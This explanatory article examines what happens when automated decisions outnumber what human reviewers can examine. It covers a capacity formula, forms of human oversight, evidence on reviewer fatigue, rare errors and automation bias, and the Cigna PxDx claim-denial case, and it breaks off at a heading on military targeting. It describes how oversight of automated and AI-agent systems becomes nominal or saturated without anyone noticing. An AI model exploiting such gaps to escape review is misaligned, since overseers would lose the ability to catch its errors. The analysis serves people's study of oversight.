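# When AI Decisions Outnumber What People Can Review

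## What does it mean for AI decisions to exceed human review capacity?

Human review means that a person examines an automated system's decision before or after it takes effect. Organisations and lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard in many fields, including cancer screening, electronic trading, insurance and military targeting. AI decisions exceed human review capacity when a system decides more cases in a given time (its throughput) than the available people can properly examine in that time (their review capacity).

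Suppose a system decides 5,000 cases an hour and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or five an hour. Five people review its work, and each needs six minutes to examine a case properly, so together they review 50 cases an hour. Coverage, the share of all decisions that a person properly examines, is therefore 1%. If the reviewers pick cases at random and make no mistakes, they find one wrong decision every 20 hours on average. The system makes about 100 wrong decisions in that time, so about 99 go undetected.

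The system decides 5,000 cases an hour, and each takes six minutes to review, so the organisation would need 500 reviewers on duty whenever the system runs to examine them all. Its five reviewers could look at every case only by spending 3.6 seconds on each.

The number of reviewers needed does not depend on the error rate. A system ten times as accurate would still need 500 people for full review, and together they would find one wrong decision every two hours. Better accuracy reduces the harm per thousand unreviewed decisions, but it does not increase the share of decisions that people can review, and it may encourage an organisation to automate more.

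### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on how patent offices, courts and scientific journals might cope with AI-written submissions, puts the general condition in one line. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each case takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. In the example, V is 5,000 cases an hour, L is a tenth of an hour and C is five reviewer-hours. Reviewing every case would take V × L, or 500 reviewer-hours, so the coverage, C divided by V × L, is 1%.

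C is usually smaller than the staff list suggests, because people tire, take breaks and have other duties. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a maximum workload for each shift and that operators do nothing else while on oversight duty. If the five reviewers in the example can review well for only 45 minutes of each hour, C drops to 3.75 and coverage to 0.75%.

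L is harder to estimate because it depends on the case and the question. A patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts two questions about one photograph: a reviewer can quickly confirm that it shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Naito also counts the work before and after the judgement. A reviewer first has to work out what kind of statement is on the screen (a fact, an inference, an opinion) and afterwards has to act on the verdict, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. An organisation that times only the judgement will therefore underestimate its load.

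An organisation can also meet the condition on paper by lowering L, the review time per case. At 3.6 seconds a case, 5,000 cases take exactly five reviewer-hours, so a team with five hours available would meet it. The formula is therefore a real constraint only if someone sets the required depth of review beforehand, on grounds other than the number of staff. Naito suggests plotting daily workload against missed defects and later reversals, then keeping the workload below the point where errors start to climb. Nobody has yet done this for the formula as a whole, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since reviewers cannot spend more time than they have, but L has not been measured in most of the places where people would want to use the formula.

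Naito's paper excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff on the grounds that the institution controls its own caseload. This matters for Naito's further argument that load will eventually outgrow capacity wherever submissions are open to anyone. The comparison of hourly load with hourly capacity still applies to hospitals.

When the condition fails and no decision may take effect without approval, cases wait. In the example, 4,950 of them join the queue every hour. After one eight-hour day 39,600 are waiting, enough to occupy the five reviewers for another 99 days, and the next day adds another 39,600. Reviewers can catch up after a busy week, but the queue grows without limit if the average load stays above capacity.

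The organisation can instead let most cases through unreviewed, which keeps the remaining reviews sound but leaves 99% of decisions unexamined. Or reviewers can speed up and give each case less attention. This is the hardest outcome to see from outside, because the records list a reviewer for every case. At the extreme, it becomes nominal review, in which reviewers record approvals for cases they had no real chance to examine.

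Thin review also makes its own failures hard to see. Write p for the chance that a decision is wrong and d for the chance that review catches a wrong one. The organisation sees V × p × d errors in each period and misses V × p × (1 − d). In the example, faultless reviewers who check 1% of decisions catch 0.05 errors an hour and miss 4.95. A manager who counts only caught errors sees one every 20 hours, and would see fewer if the reviewers were less careful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the condition "oversight saturation" when it occurs in teams of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The report warns that it can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through.

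Low review coverage can be acceptable, depending on the harm each error causes. Five wrong decisions an hour may be tolerable if each one misfiles an email, but not if each one sends a cancer patient home. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks could escalate, argues that effective human control does not require manual review of every action, since automated checks and limits on what a system may do can provide some of that control. Low coverage becomes a problem when an organisation, a regulator or the public relies on reviews that nobody has time to do.

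### Forms of human oversight

The review load depends on when a person steps in. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it, so V is the system's entire output and the example needs its 500 reviewers. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined this similarly in its 2019 ethics guidelines, as the capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system". According to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, such intervention is in many cases neither possible nor necessarily desirable.

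People use the phrase "human in the loop" in different ways. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the phrase to anyone involved in a particular decision, including people who merely rubber-stamp it. They chose this broad definition because laws often put a person into the process without making sure that the person can do the job. A narrower sense that excludes people who only rubber-stamp decisions is more useful for counting reviewers.

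With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The person does not review each case, so the workload depends on how many alarms go off and how long each one takes to understand. Watching is of little use if the person cannot stop anything, so the EDPS checklist includes a formal power to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

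Review after the fact begins once a decision has taken effect. An organisation can choose how many cases to sample, but it still has to work out whether it has enough reviewers. The checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. In the running example, that would be 500 cases an hour and would need 50 reviewers, ten times the team. A late review also cannot prevent harm in the case being reviewed. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

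Under review on complaint, the people affected choose which cases get reviewed. European law offers a version of this, a right "to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the law for giving no guidance on how to judge the quality of the later review. If one person in a hundred complained in the example, the five reviewers could just keep up. But people complain only about decisions that hurt them, so a wrongly granted loan or a missed fraud is never reviewed. They also have to know that a decision was made before they can complain about it.

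Crootof and colleagues describe how MIDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's system, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, and treated their silence as grounds to seize wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the findings were wrong. Among the cases that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is a poor result for a safeguard. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added.

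### Volume and speed

Having too many cases is a different problem from having too little time per decision, although people often confuse them. A volume gap means that there are more cases than reviewers can handle, though each case could wait for a reviewer. Cancer screening is mostly like this. A mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, can wait until a radiologist is free, and the difficulty is the number of mammograms to read.

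A gap in speed means that each decision is over before a person can react, so adding reviewers does not help. Online advertising auctions, for example, clear in milliseconds. Electronic trading has gaps in both volume and speed, since firms send enormous numbers of orders and each one may trade within a fraction of a second.

Which remedies can work depends on this distinction. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation whose agents exceed what its reviewers can handle to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. Adding reviewers helps only with volume. Delay can help with both, but it sacrifices the speed that was often the reason for automating. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator might want that slowdown, and could require human approval of individual trades to moderate high-frequency trading.

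When a response can't wait, it has to be automatic. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. People can respond to slower failures, but they need more time than it takes to press a button. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has had no such preparation.

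### What review is meant to provide

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for involving a person in an automated decision, including preserving jobs. The most obvious is to catch errors. Reviewing only a small share of decisions undermines this purpose most directly, because reviewers cannot correct cases they never see.

Another purpose of human review is to apply judgment in unusual cases. A program's estimate of the risk of an operation may depend on blood transfusions being available, which is usually reasonable but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this. A small team may be enough for this kind of review if the unusual cases reach it, but the EDPS cautions against assuming that they will, because systems often fail to detect cases beyond their competence.

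People also want someone to answer for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer with 3.6 seconds has at most the power to decide. Holding that reviewer responsible gives the organisation someone to blame but does not protect the public. Lastly, the person affected may need a remedy: reasons for the decision, a chance to contest it, and an official who can reverse it. For this, reviewers need time only for the people who ask, who are far fewer than everyone affected.

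Reviewers need more than time, so an organisation can satisfy V × L ≤ C and still have useless review. Review also cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until its makers have fixed it. A system that meets this standard makes few errors, so its reviewers must look for errors that rarely occur.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw this as an irony of automation. Engineers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching the machine, which people do badly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they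 are. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the EDPS quoted the passage as still relevant 42 years later.

The half-hour limit does not apply directly to case reviewers, because they get a new file every few minutes, while Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process. But errors are rare in both jobs. At ten cases an hour and one error per thousand cases, each reviewer in the running example sees a wrong decision about once every 100 hours.

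## Does review get worse when reviewers have more cases and less time?

The five reviewers in the running example find one wrong decision every 20 hours only if they never overlook an error. If they caught 70% of the errors in the cases they review, they would find one about every 29 hours. That catch rate could fall if reviewers have too little time for each case, if errors are rare, or if the machine is usually right. An overloaded team often faces all three conditions at once, but they call for different remedies, so studies that come close to isolating one of them are useful.

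### Too little time for each case

The largest body of evidence on review time comes from US patent examiners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman relied on the fact that each promotion at the US Patent and Trademark Office cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

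Supervisors assign applications largely at random within each technical group, and Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Their data covered 1.16 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after adjusting for years of experience. The office granted 68% of the applications in the sample.

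Time pressure pushes examiners towards approval because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it. Examiners with fewer hours searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected less often for obviousness, which takes especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Patents granted after an examiner's promotion were less likely to win approval in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. That makes it harder to argue that senior examiners had simply become better at recognising good inventions.

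Besides reducing the time examiners have for review, promotion to the top two steps lets them sign off work without a colleague's check, which might itself make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose at the lower steps, where examiners gain no such power. For a study without an experiment, this is strong evidence that less time leads to weaker review.

Studies of radiologists also find more errors under heavier workloads, though these studies are easier to dispute. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted errors by 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at a US academic hospital. The specialists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The hospital's checks found only a fraction of all errors, and the researchers could not adjust for shift length or scan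 difficulty. If busy shifts contain more simple scans, as the researchers think possible, these figures understate the effect of volume.

In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues studied 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. They report that shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Some of this gap would exist even if the risk per scan stayed the same, because reading more scans gives more chances to make a mistake. Ivanovic and colleagues avoid that problem by dividing errors by scans. A smaller study of trainees, reported by the trade publication Radiology Business, found that the odds of a miss were nearly three times as high on high-volume shifts.

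Reading speed is harder to study than workload. Small experiments in which radiologists read faster than usual have tended to find more misses, but in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin object that many such studies use too few readers and images to support general claims. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports contrary evidence. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT reports that contained errors and 25.0 minutes on comparable reports without them. The error group had only 27 CT examinations, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. Difficult scans also take longer and lead to more mistakes, which can hide the harm caused by rushing.

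### Long sessions and the CO-OPS trial

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Bainbridge later gave the same limit for control-room operators. If mammogram readers tire like this, they should miss more cancers near the end of a batch.

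Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order, the same women come last for both. In the trial, known as CO-OPS, software randomly chose whether the second reader saw each batch in the same order as the first or in reverse. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers.

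Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so a gain that large is unlikely. A later analysis of individual readers found almost the same odds of detecting a cancer at the 40th case as at the first (a ratio of 0.987, with an interval from 0.929 to 1.048), so a steep decline within a batch is also unlikely.

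CO-OPS did not test workload. Readers in both groups had the same number of cases and worked at their own pace, and the researchers did not record their breaks or hours. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so fatigue might set in later. Changing the order would not help if readers miss cancers at a constant rate throughout the batch, either because cancers are rare or because the whole day is too full.

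The same research group (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) later combined batches that readers had examined without a break, in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They followed readers through up to 200 women in a row, counted cancers that appeared over the next three years, and found no significant fall in detection. Readers sped up from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds a case, and the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

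A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women did find a decline. Over the first 100 cases, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The English study's central estimate is similar. Compounded over 100 cases, it is a fall of about 4% in the odds of detecting a cancer, but the confidence interval includes no change. Over 200 cases, that interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%, so a moderate decline remains possible.

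Mammogram readers may sustain their performance better than Mackworth's observers did because each image stays on the screen until they move on. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe, performance declined over a session only when the workload was high. A reanalysis of five laboratory datasets, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, found the largest decline among people reading 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. The reassuring English results therefore apply best to experts who control their own pace. Reviewers who must keep up with a growing queue work in conditions closer to those that produced declines.

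However, errors were more common late in very long shifts. In Hanna and colleagues' data, they peaked between the 10th and 12th hours of work. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of the field, describes a study in which trainees on long shifts made major errors in 2% of their reports during the final two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

### Errors that seldom occur

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it with simulated X-rays of luggage. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that participants missed quadrupled, as Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This differs from losing vigilance, since people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. They stop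 searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

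The radiologists also raised somewhat more false alarms in the laboratory, on 27% of the healthy cases against 20% in the clinic, although chance could explain that difference. A reader can always catch more cancers by calling more cases suspicious. Psychologists therefore separate a reader's threshold for reporting from the ability to tell targets and non-targets apart, which they measure as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

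H is the share of targets the reader reports, F is the share of non-targets the reader reports, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. The figures from Evans and colleagues give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If that difference is real, the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from non-cancers in the clinic, as well as more reluctant to report cancers. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 50 cancers.

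The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory nobody would call a patient back for a biopsy, so a false alarm had no consequences for patients and readers may have reported more freely. Evans and colleagues reply that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Changing only the prevalence was impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how well readers separated healthy from diseased cases overall.

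The effect can even reverse. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report fractures when few X-rays showed one, while doctors from other specialties became more likely to report them. These experiments also don't cover insurance claims or loan files, where a reviewer compares facts instead of searching an image, so applying the 30% miss rate to such work would be a guess.

Still, the result matters for the running example, because errors at 0.1% are rarer than cancers in a screening clinic. Improving the system would make them even rarer, and reviewers might then miss a larger share of them. But if errors fell tenfold, reviewers would overlook fewer in total unless their miss rate also rose tenfold.

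### A machine that is usually right

A reviewer who agrees with every output of a system that is 99.9% accurate will be right 999 times in 1,000 but will catch none of the system's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is therefore hard to notice in ordinary performance figures.

Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced the scores, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results:

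| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice, because correct advice probably helped the radiologists on the other cases. Sánchez also points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the fake system was wrong far more often than real ones. It's unclear which way the high error rate biases the result. Frequent mistakes might have made the radiologists suspicious. If so, a more reliable system would mislead them more often on the few cases it gets wrong.

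Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that wrong AI advice leads reviewers into errors, but suggest that experience protects some of them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, though that figure comes from only 30 readings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology trainees chose the right next step for 84.0% of simulated cases with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Wrong estimates lowered diagnostic accuracy only among early-stage trainees.

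An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten English breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A reviewer who sees only a system's approvals is in a similar position, but the study cannot reliably estimate the size of the effect because it tested only ten readers on cases chosen for their errors.

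People may defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

Long use of AI may weaken the skills reviewers need. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI assistance became routine. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI. The 19 doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, so this early evidence needs to be tested in a stronger study.

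AI advice can still make reviewers more accurate on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants who saw AI feedback on X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. AI support also improved cancer detection in a large screening trial. But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors has to do well on the cases the AI gets wrong, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

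### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Naito's advice to keep the workload below the point where errors start to climb assumes that such a point exists. Some people go further and expect review to collapse beyond a certain load, which is plausible if reviewers eventually stop examining cases and approve them by default. The patent data allow a rough check because the office cut examiners' time in six steps. The table uses the hours for the artificial intelligence field and the average rise in grant rates across all fields, before adjusting for experience.

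| Promotion to | Cut in hours | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 12% | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 11% | 3.9 |
| GS-12 | 10% | 3.8 |
| GS-13 | 13% | 3.3 |
| GS-13 with partial signing power | 8% | 2.0 |
| GS-14 | 8% | 1.8 |

Each 1% cut in time went with a rise of between a quarter and two-fifths of a point, with no sudden jump. After the adjustment for experience, the rises are smaller and less even, but there is still no sudden jump at the low end. The decline therefore looks gradual over this range.

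Ivanovic and colleagues came closer to searching for a threshold by looking for the shift volumes that best divided low-error from high-error work. They recommended a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. But such a search will find a best dividing line in any rising curve, even a smooth one. The lines also moved depending on how many the researchers asked for: 26 scans with one line, 19 and 28 with two, and 24, 66 and 90 with three. With three lines, the error rate rose from 1.59 per 1,000 scans to 2.44 and then 3.03, but fell to 2.07 on the busiest shifts, where a collapse under heavy load would have produced the steepest rise. There were few shifts that busy.

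Neither study rules out a collapse. Patent examiners at the top grade still had about half their original time, whereas the overloaded reviewers in the running example have a hundredth of theirs. Nobody can read a claims file in 3.6 seconds, so there must be a minimum time below which review fails. That minimum may be lower for images, since experts can sometimes sense that a medical image is abnormal within a quarter of a second. Averages can also hide collapses, because if each reviewer gives up suddenly but at a different load, the group's average will still decline gradually.

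To learn whether review worsens gradually or drops sharply past a certain workload, researchers would have to assign workloads at random, from comfortable to extreme, and measure how many known errors each reviewer catches at each level. They would need separate results for each reviewer and would have to test several workloads close to any suspected breaking point. They would then test whether a curve with a sharp bend predicts new data better than a smooth one. Lowering the workload again would show whether reviewers recover at once or keep approving by habit. Ivanovic and colleagues call for part of this, a forward-looking study that varies only the number of cases per shift. Nobody appears to have made all these measurements.

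One obstacle is that researchers need roughly 60 errors at each workload to distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 70% one. If they waited for errors to turn up, the five reviewers in the running example would need about 1,200 hours per workload. Planting known errors would remove most of that delay.

### Which countermeasures have worked in tests

Planted cases are useful first of all for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. The organisation knows which of these cases contain errors, so it can calculate the catch rate directly, which it cannot do from the errors reviewers happen to report. Airport security already adds simulated weapons to X-ray images as standard practice. Evans and colleagues proposed their hospital method as a routine audit, and no radiologist in the clinic reported recognising a planted case. The researchers had to invent names and histories for the planted cases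 and keep the results out of official records. The measured catch rate applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones.

Planting cases to keep reviewers alert takes more of their time. Wolfe and colleagues mixed ten bursts of 40 luggage images, in which half the images had targets, into 1,000 images where only 2% did. Participants were told after each image in a burst whether they had been right. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Similar bursts did improve that ability among airport screeners and specialists who read cervical smears. The benefit fades within a few dozen cases, and 400 extra images for every 1,000 real ones is a lot of added work for a team that is already short of time.

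Chen and Howe tried to make room for planted cases by dropping the second reader. Each volunteer examined half as many test images, plus enough planted ones to raise the overall share containing a target to 44%. Compared with double reading, this produced more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling targets from non-targets, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their volunteers were young adults looking for letters and blurred discs, so trained radiologists might respond differently. The choice of planted case also matters. In Wolfe's experiments, frequent decoy tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. Similarly, an insurer should not expect planted arithmetic errors to help its reviewers spot wrongly denied treatments.

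Short compulsory breaks are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. European rules limit continuous viewing in airport security to about 20 minutes, and English guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Yet baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute sessions. English mammogram readers recalled more healthy women after a break and found no more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length that readers choose. The case for limiting whole shifts is stronger, because errors increase after the tenth hour.

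More time allows a better review, but forcing people to slow down does not guarantee one. A delay or a chance to correct the answer helps in simple searches, where people press "nothing there" out of habit. In difficult searches, neither reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

Many designers prefer reviewers to record a judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography worked partly this way, looking at each image first without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial compared the whole AI-supported procedure with ordinary double reading, so we can't tell from it what effect the viewing order had.

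People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. In the X-ray study that found a loss of 4.8 points from wrong feedback, and 9.6 among students, participants had recorded their answers before they saw the feedback. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees who revised their first reading of a mammogram sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Deciding first does give an organisation a record of the reviewer's unaided judgement, so it can see how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's. To find out whether this method also reduces automation bias, researchers would need to compare reviewers who decide first with others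 who see the machine's answer from the start, on the same cases.

Training alone looks like a weak defence against AI errors. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given AI suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound ones. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the doctors reliable at catching the AI's mistakes.

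## What happens when every decision still needs a human signature?

An organisation can require a person to approve every decision and still let the number of decisions grow. To tell whether reviewers are really checking the decisions, an outsider needs to know what they saw, how long they had and how often they disagreed with the machine. Public accounts of health insurance, military targeting and software development give only some of this information.

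### Health insurance and Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023 the US investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about one of the largest American health insurers. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to refuse them.

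Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made it much cheaper to refuse claims. For each treatment, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who signs the refusal.

According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At six minutes a claim, as in the running example, the same reviews would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for the two months.

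In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing written with its opponents, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no alternative. An internal scorecard allows a rough check. It listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, each case would have received less than ten seconds on average. The estimate assumes that the scorecard counted refusals, as former Cigna doctors said. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

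The two sides are closer on what the doctors saw. Former employees said medical directors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna says the directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list doesn't include medical records, so much of the disagreement is about whether checking the codes counts as a review.

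Cigna argues that these claims need no more than that. The Cigna Group says in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, involves no AI, and applies only after the patient has had the treatment. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that medical directors receive no more than 50 claims at a time. If a review only involves checking whether a code is on a list, a few seconds may well be enough, but the software has already made that check and the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment.

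Judgment matters when the codes leave out something relevant. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although patients need the test to find out whether they have one. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary. A closer look does not guarantee a better decision, since the second refusal also cited his records.

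How often medical directors overruled the software is unknown. Cigna says that 94% of claims subject to PxDx are paid automatically, but no doctor sees those. The overrule rate would be the share of the other 6% that medical directors decided to pay. Appeals are not a good substitute, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A congressional letter to Cigna cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but ProPublica reported that this rate applies to prior authorisations, which insurers decide before treatment.

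PxDx also shows that cheap approval can increase the number of decisions. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Having a doctor examine each claim could have cost more than that, so Cigna would have had little reason to refuse them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the case continue. The judge held that Cigna could not satisfy that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot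 even oversee the algorithm. But a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. The judge also found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through the algorithm, PxDx.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed, they will exchange arguments about the class until March 2027. Cigna's documents may eventually show how long doctors spent on claims and how often they disagreed with the software.

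### Military targeting and the strike on Minab

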